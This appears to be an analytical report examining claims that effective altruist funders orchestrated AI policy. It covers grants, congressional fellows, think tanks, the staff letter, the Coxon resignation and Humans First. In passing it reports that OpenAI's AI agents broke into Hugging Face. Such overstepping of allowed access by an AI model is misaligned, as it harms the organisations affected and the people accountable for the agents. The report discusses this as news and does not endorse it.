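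| Public fear is its product | Fear that rose after its campaigns, mostly among people they reached | The same fear among people they never reached | Rarely on a national scale |

If the six premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all six being true would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. But the premises are linked, since a network that coordinates well is also more likely to change policy. The combined chance could therefore be higher, though it cannot exceed the chance of the least likely premise.

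Washington has many lobbies, in the sense of networks with money, people in policy jobs and a common plan. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay for fellows in government. Horizon's director pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund fellows in Congress. Venkatasubramanian compared Open Philanthropy's network to one built by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google.

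The same premises are true of the movement's opponents. *Politico*'s *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a "loosely coordinated" campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. Leading the Future had $100 million to spend, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. This does not excuse a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest, a reasonable rule that would apply to every funder.

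Politico found many of the fellows' placements on Horizon's own website, so they were hardly secret. But a senator's constituents would have had to know that Horizon existed and then trace its money to Open Philanthropy, which falls well short of the "full disclosure" that Skaggs wanted. Some people have also dropped the name "effective altruist" for "AI safety", which can look like concealment too. According to *The soul of EA is in trouble*, they are partly building political alliances too large for a niche ideology. Some of them may have lost interest in effective altruism, while others may be avoiding a name that has become a liability.

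Not every accusation depends on all six premises. Raji's complaint holds if a funded network put people in policy jobs and changed what lawmakers worked on, even if nobody coordinated or hid anything. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a system that could run without a plan, with each participant pursuing a separate interest. In its account, companies commission safety tests, the testers publicise alarming results, donors subsidise journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear creates demand for more testers. The foundation's "blob" is broader than effective altruism because it also includes people who used to campaign against online disinformation.

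Trump's word "hoax" implies that the danger is unreal, which doesn't follow from any of the six premises. Even if doctors and health charities had planned every anti-smoking law in secret, cigarettes would still cause cancer.

### Groups with one funder that oppose each other

Suppose a foundation funds two groups, one campaigning for a bill and the other against it. The foundation has influence, because its money lets both groups do more. But it has not orchestrated the result, because it would have funded the winner whichever side won.

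Bordelon reports that Open Philanthropy gave $5.2 million in 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, now attacks the utilitarians at AI companies. Two people with ties to both Anthropic and Open Philanthropy also took opposite sides on licensing AI, the policy that critics thought the effective altruist network existed to promote. Jason Matheny, who was a trustee of Anthropic and ran the think tank RAND with the help of Open Philanthropy grants, recommended in 2023 that Congress require licences. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that licensing "looks like picking winners".

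The disagreements have continued. In October 2026, the AI safety writer Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. A forum discussion, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, cites campaigner Holly Elmore's complaint that many effective altruist institutions don't want to fund public campaigns for a pause in AI development.

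These quarrels are good evidence against a tightly run plan but weaker evidence against a loose one, because everyone involved agrees that AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments should act. A donor might even fund a radical group to make a moderate one look sensible, but an accuser would need to show that the donor chose the two groups for that purpose. A quarrel is the strongest evidence against coordination when it harms the donor's goals, for example when one grantee helps defeat a bill that the donor wanted.

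### Strangers who reach the same view

Two doctors who have never met stop prescribing the same drug in the same month because both have read a new report linking it to liver damage. Someone who saw only the dates might suspect they had planned it together.

How far agreement should raise the suspicion of a plan depends on how likely the agreement would have been without one:

odds of a plan after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence with a plan ÷ chance of the evidence without one)

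Suppose the chance of a plan starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the doctors would have agreed 90% of the time with a plan and 60% of the time without one, their agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the chance to about 27%. A message telling each of them when to stop might be 50 times as likely with a plan as without one, which would raise the chance from 20% to about 93%. A list of people who all fear AI is weak evidence, like the doctors' dates, and proving orchestration would take evidence more like the message.

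Many people who fear AI have no obvious connection to effective altruism. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without a company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for their work on deep learning and began warning about AI in 2023. He says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton had just left Google.

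People who have never met can have learned from the same source. Venkatasubramanian thought it was clever of the movement to reach students early, because views formed at that age last. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Bengio and also runs an AI company, has seen much the same evidence and isn't worried. Experts can therefore reach different conclusions from similar evidence, which leaves room for friends, teachers and employers to influence what they believe.

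Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His resignation shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone is acting from conviction or as part of a coordinated campaign. The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, calls the publicity around his resignation part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". Goertzel reports that before working at OpenAI or Anthropic, Coxon had been a fellow at a London college with reported effective altruist funding and had received a scholarship from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

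If that is right, Coxon probably didn't form his fears only from what he saw inside the companies. But it doesn't show that anyone helped him choose the date or write the announcement. Goertzel himself thinks the fears are sincere, and Coxon reportedly gave up his shares by leaving two months before he was due to receive them, which makes it less likely that he was taking part in a publicity campaign.

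### Epistemic communities

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their subject works, standards for judging evidence and a policy they want governments to adopt. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, gives the example of the nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Members of such a community meet, cite one another and often campaign for the same thing, but this doesn't require a conspiracy or anyone giving orders.

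Belfield applied the idea to AI researchers in general, using five conditions that make an epistemic community more persuasive:

- The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
- The community has access to decision-makers and understands them.
- Respected data exist, and the community's aims fit the norms of existing institutions.
- It gets involved early, or while officials are still settling technical details.
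- It is credible, and more united than its rivals.

Washington in 2023 suited such a community well because ChatGPT was new, Congress had few staff who understood AI, and hardly any rules existed. Belfield had expected the opportunity to shrink as the terms of debate became fixed and the subject became more political. The subject had become more political by September 2026, when the Pentagon was posting slogans about effective altruism.

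The AI safety movement only partly fits the definition. Its members share a belief about catastrophic risk but disagree about licences, pauses and whether to work for AI companies. Their expertise is also disputed. Andreessen asks what observation would prove their predictions wrong, and Venkatasubramanian asks what the predictions are based on. Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, belonged to the field himself.

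Raji and Venkatasubramanian belong to a community of researchers on fairness and accountability in AI, which had its own conferences, evidence about biased systems and, in the Blueprint, a policy programme. Part of the 2023 dispute was therefore between two groups of experts competing for the attention of Congress. Venkatasubramanian thought that Congress would give technology only "one shot" before losing interest, so any time spent on extinction would leave less for everything else.

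An epistemic community can sometimes orchestrate an outcome. In April 2018, 50 researchers promised to boycott a South Korean university, KAIST, because they feared it was helping an arms company build autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. The researchers had agreed on an aim, acted together and apparently got what they wanted, though there was little work to divide. They acted publicly, under their own names, and few people would call it sinister. The claim against effective altruists sounds like an accusation largely because of the alleged secrecy.

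### Motives on both sides

Nearly everyone in this dispute gains something if others believe them. Andreessen and Sacks both come from venture capital, and Andreessen's firm invests in companies that new rules could burden. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen said he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Forlini reports that the Trump administration fears losing ground to China and also fears that a slowdown would hurt a stock market lifted by AI shares. Curi and Caputo's sources said that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil, and the midterm elections were weeks away.

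The effective altruists accused of orchestrating AI policy also have interests at stake. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and has promised to put any returns into philanthropy. Stock (2026) notes in *Effective Altruism’s big payday* that Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Stock also remarks that utilitarians can easily persuade themselves that a self-serving act is for the general good. A donor could sincerely want safer AI and also want Anthropic's shares to rise, because the shares will pay for the safety work.

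People also move between the funder and the company. Carlsmith (2025) announced one such move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, stressing that the views were personal but showing a draft to both organisations' communications staff before publishing. Sharing the draft could be ordinary courtesy to two employers, but it shows how close the organisations are.

A person's motives for making a claim matter most when there is little other evidence for it. The grants that Bordelon listed are on record, so readers can check them regardless of who benefits from the story. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that regulating the most advanced models would help small start-ups more than OpenAI or Anthropic, but many experts disputed this. Open Philanthropy's ties to both companies are a good reason to want independent evidence for his claim.

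Alexander points to a discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei debated the risk of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and others. Amodei had no job in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. He can't have invented the fear to sell Anthropic's products, though he could still find it useful now. The discussion also supports critics who blame ideology, because it shows that Amodei was talking about strategy with leading figures in AI safety years before he had a company to protect.

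## The network's money, posts and coordination

The existence of a funded network is the easiest of the six premises to check because large foundations publish many of their grants. In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose earlier work David Sacks had relied on, published a new map of funding for groups concerned about existential risk from AI. Her total was $2.879 billion, of which she attributed roughly $2 billion (about 71%) to Coefficient Giving. Eleven months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported her previous total as more than $1 billion. The donors she named then were Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried.

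### What the $2.879 billion includes

Weiss-Blatt's total adds together past grants, capital that donors have transferred and commitments they are projected to make. Suppose a donor moves $100 million into a new foundation, which gives away $40 million in two years and plans to give away the remaining $60 million later. Adding the transfer, the grants and the plan produces $200 million, although only $100 million exists and charities have received only $40 million. Weiss-Blatt may have avoided counting any dollar twice, but her total still mixes money that groups have received with money they may receive.

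The funder's own figures are narrower. They come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in 2026.

| Year | Committed to AI safety | Committed to biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

If 2026 goes as planned, the AI safety column will total about $1.5 billion. The other $500 million or so that Weiss-Blatt attributes to Coefficient Giving could consist of grants from before 2024, biosecurity grants, projections for later years or policy work. The funder says its AI figures cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding", and doesn't mention policy grants, which matter most to the accusation. The two totals are therefore compatible, but only the smaller one is based on grants the funder says it has made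 or expects to make this year.

Even those commitments exceed spending. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, but some of its large grants are spread over multiple years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will get $68 million over three.

AI safety now takes a much larger share of Coefficient Giving's budget. The funder directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so AI safety received about a third. In 2026 it was on track to give away $2 billion, about half of it to AI safety. Funding for global health has not fallen in absolute terms, since GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announces that commitment from the same funder. OpenAI alone expected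 to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, about fifty times what Coefficient Giving was committing to AI safety.

A funded network does exist, and one donor, Coefficient Giving, dominates it. Macroscopic Ventures, another non-profit in the field, gave about $30 million in 2025, less than a tenth of Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments that year. The EA Forum also lists Macroscopic among the investors in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds.

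### The money expected from AI shares

Far more could come from people who own shares in AI companies. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, calculated in an interview that if the owners gave away 10% a year, American charities would receive about $40 billion more annually (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but less than 10% of all US philanthropy.

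Stan points out that this $40 billion is a modelled projection and that nobody has committed it to AI safety. A large part of the assets belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI and also funds medical research. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, which would make the company's 5% worth nearly $90 billion. But the share price has swung widely since, and the founders' pledges aren't legally binding.

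Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money. When Smith mentioned the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Berger also said he had basically no idea how much Anthropic's shareholders would give, since each will decide separately.

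These shares give the network a financial reason to want AI companies to prosper. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, written for an October 2026 meeting of AI safety strategists, Chen (2026) asked how badly funders would suffer if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn also depend heavily on AI investments. A successful campaign to slow AI could itself cause a crash, so anyone funding one with this money would be risking their own budget, which is hard to explain by greed. Their reliance on these shares does lend some support to Williams, who fears that the movement won't press the companies hard enough.

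### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could have shaped policy through the people whose salaries it funded. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon's 2023 Politico investigation, found that it funded the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows from the Horizon Institute. It had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group. Current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and in the offices of all three senators who led on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader.

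| Office | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Senator Todd Young | The fellow works on biosecurity and has little to do with AI policy |
| Senator Martin Heinrich | The fellow always works under senior staff, and the senator decides policy |
| Senator Mike Rounds | No reply |
| Senator Richard Blumenthal | Would not say whether the fellow was helping with a plan to license AI |
| House Science Committee | The fellow works under the direction of policy staff |
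| Senate Commerce Committee | The fellow worked largely on a law about chips and science, and now has a permanent job there |

The network clearly had well-placed people, but at least two of these six fellows spent most of their time on something else. Offices have a reason to play down an outsider's role, though. Open Philanthropy said on its web page that fellows would help with "drafting legislation", and photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI that September show at least two of them in the room.

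Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the institute doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said that many of its AI policy grantees don't particularly share its worries about catastrophe. An August 2022 document that Bordelon found is in some tension with Zwetsloot's statement about screening. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", although it also valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. By the time Bordelon's article appeared, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer had that wording. The document describes a preference rather than a requirement, but even a mild preference can noticeably change the makeup of a group of a dozen people.

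The fellows' employers knew where they came from. The biography of Blumenthal's fellow on Horizon's website said that the fellow had worked at OpenAI immediately before working in Congress. The public could learn much less about the money. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows after the first $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy.

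### RAND and the other think tanks

Think tanks received much more than the fellowship did. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose experts testify to Congress about AI, got $55 million from Open Philanthropy before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. These grants were nearly all its funding. The RAND Corporation, which has advised the US government since the 1940s, received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion.

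RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Bordelon that strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing its analysis or conclusions. CSET likewise said it has complete independence in choosing its research and recommendations. Rules of this kind can prevent a donor from rewriting a report, but a donor can still decide which subjects a think tank can afford to study. $15.5 million for catastrophic risk pays for a lot of research on that subject, even if nobody interferes with the work.

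The best documentary evidence of private lobbying in Bordelon's investigation is an email. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Bordelon describes as a well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep "this document and attribution off the public internet".

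Hiday confirmed the email and said that Alstott wanted privacy because the proposal wasn't final. That is a normal reason to hold back a draft, but it explains less well why he also wanted his name kept off the internet. Perhaps he feared that readers would mistake a personal proposal for RAND's. The email shows one person working quietly to get a law that the network's critics thought it wanted. It doesn't show that Open Philanthropy asked him to, and he sent it to another billionaire's network, which would be an odd choice if he were trying to keep the plan within his own.

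Coefficient Giving has become more open about wanting to supply governments with staff. Berger told Smith that philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire those experts. The funder announced in 2026 that Caleb Watney would lead its AI policy work in Washington.

### How the community holds together

A network can get many people working toward the same goals without a plan. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Ahmed and colleagues published in the journal First Monday in 2024, describes how overlapping groups of effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk merged into one community. The paper examines four of the community's practices: web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and competitions with cash prizes. In their account,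 building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might read a forecast on a forum, take advice to work on AI safety, win an essay prize and then publish research that the next student reads.

Members then take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they keep contributing to the debate about AI. Ahmed and colleagues describe a way of recruiting and persuading people, which could leave Washington with many advisers who agree with each other without anyone directing them. That influence would be a serious concern for anyone who thinks the shared beliefs are wrong.

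Coefficient Giving has recently gone further by deciding which organisations the field lacks and helping to create them, which it describes as "part of our jobs". Through Project Tailwind, it looks for people to found new AI safety groups, particularly among staff of the leading AI companies. It has also committed $160 million to a new research organisation, Resolution, and encourages existing grantees to propose bigger plans. Choosing who does what is part of what separates orchestration from mere influence, so this is the strongest evidence the funder itself has supplied for the accusers' case. However, most of the named projects are technical research, and paying mathematicians to study AI does not show that the funder orchestrates legislation.

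The funder has also made its decisions faster and less centralized. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, and one $10 million grant went through 12 days after the first conversation. This makes it harder to run a detailed central plan, though staff who already agree with each other could still make similar choices.

### The staff letter

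Wang's October 2026 investigation in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, is the most detailed recent attempt to prove coordination. Wang argues that effective altruists exploited three events to win support for a slowdown: the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* by AI company staff, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

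OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and the letter appeared on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. About 86% of those 1,324 had signed before the public saw the letter. The letter was coordinated, because hundreds of people at rival companies don't sign the same text unless somebody circulates it and collects the names.

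The letter openly credited two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, with organisational support. Wang describes it as a call for the government to slow AI development down, but the signatories only asked for help in building the tools to do so. Someone may sign such a request while hoping the tools are never used.

The signatories also agreed on little beyond the text. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and five of Anthropic's founders. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam commented that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the same customers, both endorsed the letter. An effective altruist plan could explain why all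 these people signed, but so could a week of headlines about AI agents breaking into another company.

Whether the letter was "premeditated", as Wang put it, depends on when the organisers started collecting names. If they started only after 21 July, they were reacting quickly to the break-in. If they started weeks earlier, they had planned the letter but could not have planned it around an incident that was not yet public. A dated early draft would settle the question, and would be much better evidence than anyone's career history.

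### Grading the links

Wang's case about the letter consists mostly of links between its organisers and effective altruism. Page Hedley and Steven Adler lead Guidelight. The best evidence that either man belongs to the movement would be his saying so. Wang relies instead on jobs, grants, forum accounts and donations, some of which prove much more than others.

| Link that Wang draws | What it proves | Strength |
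|---|---|---|
| Hedley spoke at EA Global, the movement's main conference, in 2016 and has had an account on its forum since 2015 | He took an active part in the movement ten years ago | Strong |
| Hedley was a director of Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025 | He worked for an organisation that advises donors on AI safety | Strong |
| Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund | His employer once shared a donor with other EA groups | Very weak |
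| Hedley advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving | He works with a grantee of the main funder | Moderate |
| The Forecasting Research Institute has an account on the EA forum | Somebody there signed up | Almost none |
| Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute | He worked for a different movement | None |
| Adler gave to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group Anthropic funds | He and Anthropic backed the same side in an election | Weak |
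| Encode AI lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters | It takes money from a fund that Jaan Tallinn finances | Strong for money |

*Strength here means strength as evidence of a tie to effective altruism. None of the links is evidence of a joint plan.*

The links are enough to place Hedley in or near effective altruism. The FTX money is not further evidence of this, because the Future Fund closed in November 2022, before Hedley became a director at Longview.

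The case fails for Adler. Wang calls Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, a "fellow effective altruist". Crawford is known for promoting progress studies, which investigates how technological and economic progress happens and how to get more of it. In 2021 he wrote a post on the EA forum asking its readers to help him find the crux of the disagreement between their movement and his. He evidently had an account there despite belonging to a different movement, so having an account is weak evidence that someone is an effective altruist. Even if Crawford were one, his employees need not be. Adler also used to work on safety at OpenAI, which explains his interest in the subject better than a job at a progress institute does.

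Chains of association are easy to find in any small field. Suppose that 2,000 people work on AI policy and each has shared an employer, a funder or a political donation with 50 others. Each person then has 50 × 50, or 2,500, two-step routes to colleagues. If the contacts are random, the chance that none of these routes reaches a particular colleague is about e^(−2,500/2,000), or 29%. An investigator could therefore link any two people in two steps about 71% of the time. Real contacts cluster, so the true figure would differ, but a two-step link to Bankman-Fried or Moskovitz is roughly what one should expect for people who work on AI policy.

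Wang also connects the congressional response to Anthropic. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after the break-in became public, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of another bill the same day. Wang writes that both men accepted donations from Anthropic, which ranks second among Lieu's contributors and first among Obernolte's on OpenSecrets, a website that tracks political money. US law bars companies from giving directly to candidates' campaigns, and OpenSecrets' rankings combine gifts from a company's employees and its political committee. The donations therefore show that people at Anthropic liked these congressmen, possibly because both worked on AI before they received the money.

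### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that he had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic and that neither company was acting responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post published five days later, reports that the thread had 169 million views, 28 times as many as an earlier, well-known resignation from OpenAI. Some colleagues called the thread "broadly accurate", and Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more" than he disagreed.

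Goertzel describes the London fellowship and the scholarship that link Coxon to effective altruism. Coxon held the fellowship in 2021 at Newspeak House, which calls itself a college of political technology. The 2022 scholarship was reportedly worth $20,159 and came from a programme for people who want to improve the long-term future. Goertzel took that figure from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates charities, and admits the figure is "online gossip at this point" because the records naming recipients no longer seem to be public.

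The scholarship is better evidence of Coxon's earlier views than the Newspeak House fellowship, because an applicant has to ask for a scholarship. People go to Newspeak House for many reasons, and a fellow there may not know who its donors are. But having held those views before joining OpenAI wouldn't make his description of the companies false.

Goertzel's larger claim is that Coxon followed a playbook. He notes that 80,000 Hours has long told people who want to make a difference to take jobs at the leading AI companies and change them from inside. He also thinks Coxon's resignation was probably timed to have the most effect. But thousands of people have read that advice, so it can't show that Coxon was acting on instructions. Anyone who resigns in protest would like the public to notice, whether or not they have help. Proving a coordinated campaign would take something like a draft of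 the thread with other people's edits, or messages to journalists from before 8 September.

Coxon himself points to incentives. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He gave a fuller account to about 200 people at Stanford University in November. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that he wants governments to limit model training to 5% of AI computing power and an international agency to check that companies comply. He thinks people "need to start publicly freaking out more" and that popular figures could persuade them to. That is an open call for a campaign to influence the public, and accusers can fairly quote it. He also told Reich, the political scientist interviewing him, that he found political activism "kind of cringe".

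Some of what Coxon said at Stanford is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was speaking for one network that included Anthropic and the organisers of the staff letter. He accused the companies of giving only "lip service" to slowing down so that their employees wouldn't leave en masse, less than four months after Amodei and four of his co-founders had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He also said that people at the Constellation Institute, an AI safety research centre, and people who wrote the AI 2027 forecast had privately discussed whether a coup led by Anthropic against the US government would benefit the world. Grayson's report of the remark gives no names, dates or documents, and discussing such a possibility is very different from planning it. If the conversation took place, it is uncomfortable for the AI safety movement, and a disciplined spokesman would be unlikely to mention it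 in public.

Someone could still have exploited the resignation without Coxon's help. Campaigners of every kind use events, and a group that quoted him the next morning may have done no more than that. Coxon doesn't seem to think the campaign is going well. "I very much feel like I'm still shouting into the wind," he said.

### Humans First

The strongest case for concealment concerns the campaign group Humans First. It describes itself as a nonpartisan social movement that puts AI's future "in the hands of everyday people". It holds town hall meetings and supports state laws such as an AI bill of rights. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the right-wing newsletter The Dossier, calls it a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists built to win over conservatives.

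According to The Dossier, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal incorporated Humans First in California while working at the Center for AI Safety, and set up a companion lobbying organisation two months later. The center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. The Dossier says Humans First's website doesn't mention its founders, and its early Instagram account featured almost only staff of organisations close to effective altruism. Joe Allen, a correspondent for Steve Bannon's programme *War Room*, co-founded the group and is now listed as a senior fellow.

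If these details are right, the charge of astroturfing is partly justified. A group that claims to speak for everyday people should say that professionals from an AI safety organisation founded it, because visitors to its website would want to know. Incorporation papers are public, but few people at a town hall will have read them.

The Dossier's evidence about money is weaker. It shows that Coefficient Giving funded the founders' employer, but not that any of the $12 million went to Humans First. It also doesn't say what the group spends or who funds it now. Calling the center an effective altruist organisation leaves out its director Hendrycks's attacks on utilitarians at AI companies.

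The newsletter makes a similar leap with the Future of Life Institute. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, invited Allen to a conference in New Orleans in January 2026, where about 90 political and civic leaders produced a Pro-Human AI Declaration. Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the Progressive Democrats of America signed it. The Dossier calls the institute "EA-funded". The EA Forum's page on the institute records $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, but also 1,500 donations from a wide range of people between 2014 and 2022. Most of the institute's wealth came from a single gift of cryptocurrency that Buterin made in 2021.

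The Dossier also calls Humans First a "censorship vehicle", but its article doesn't support the accusation and cites no bill or statement from the group that would restrict speech. It concedes that Bannon and Beck may sincerely distrust AI, after years of commentary on Silicon Valley's power, and says that the coalition's architects "didn't build these views. They harvested them." Astroturfing can still hide who is paying for a campaign when its supporters are sincere.

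## Whether the network determined what governments did

People linked to effective altruism have advised governments on AI, helped to write bills and paid for campaigns. The orchestration claim also requires that governments would have acted differently without them.

### How to test for influence

A researcher can begin by comparing what a group asked for with what the government enacted. A close match is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because experienced lobbyists often ask for what they expect to get. A poor match can also mislead, since some groups demand far more than they want and settle for less.

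Tracing who wrote the text of a law is more informative. If an unusual number appears in a group's memo in April and in a law in October, the number probably came from the group. But officials may have already decided to act and only asked the most available expert for wording.

The hardest step is to estimate what would have happened without the group. If a bill had a 60% chance of passing without it and a 75% chance with it, and the bill passed, the chance that the group made the difference is:

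(75 − 60) / 75 = 20%

This assumes that the group's support never cost the bill any votes. The same group might raise another bill's chance of passing from 5% to 40%, and that bill might still fail. The group would have had more influence over the bill that failed, so a list of wins and losses is a poor measure of influence. Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, but dates, drafts and comparable decisions elsewhere give some idea of them.

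### Britain's 2023 summit

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the strongest models. That June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, jointly declared at Bletchley Park that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". None of them agreed to a pause, and Sunak had said beforehand that Britain would not rush to regulate.

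Britain created a government body, which later became the AI Safety Institute, to test advanced models. People from the AI safety movement had good access to it. Its first partners included the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, and its advisory board included the safety researcher Paul Christiano. But the board also included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic two weeks before he announced the summit, and he wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety.

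A prime minister that keen on technology would probably have held some AI event without the movement. The movement is more likely to have influenced what the event covered. Investment took up much more of the programme at a later summit in Paris in February 2025. That month, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and moved its focus towards crime and national security.

### RAND and President Biden's order

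President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to tell the government and share its safety test results. Outside estimates put every existing model below that threshold.

That December, Politico reported that the think tank RAND had played a key part in drafting the order and that the reporting rule closely followed RAND's advice. RAND had received grants from Open Philanthropy earlier that year. But RAND routinely advises federal agencies, and its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House until 2022, so he had little need for a donor to introduce him to officials.

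The order gave RAND's experts less than they had asked for. Matheny and his colleague Jeff Alstott had both proposed licences for advanced AI. A licence would let officials stop a company from training or releasing a model, whereas under a reporting rule they only learn about it. The order ran to more than 100 pages, and the rest of it dealt with discrimination, privacy, workers' rights and many other subjects. Researchers on fairness in AI had been pressing for action on these subjects for years.

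RAND therefore probably had real influence on the reporting rule but little on whether Biden signed an order. Seven AI companies had already made voluntary safety promises at the White House in July, and officials wanted to follow them with firmer measures.

A new administration can undo most of what a think tank gained through friends in the previous one. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The government's new testing institute survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

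### California's vetoed bill

The critics' best evidence about drafting is SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers of these models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down, and it would have allowed the state to sue developers over catastrophes.

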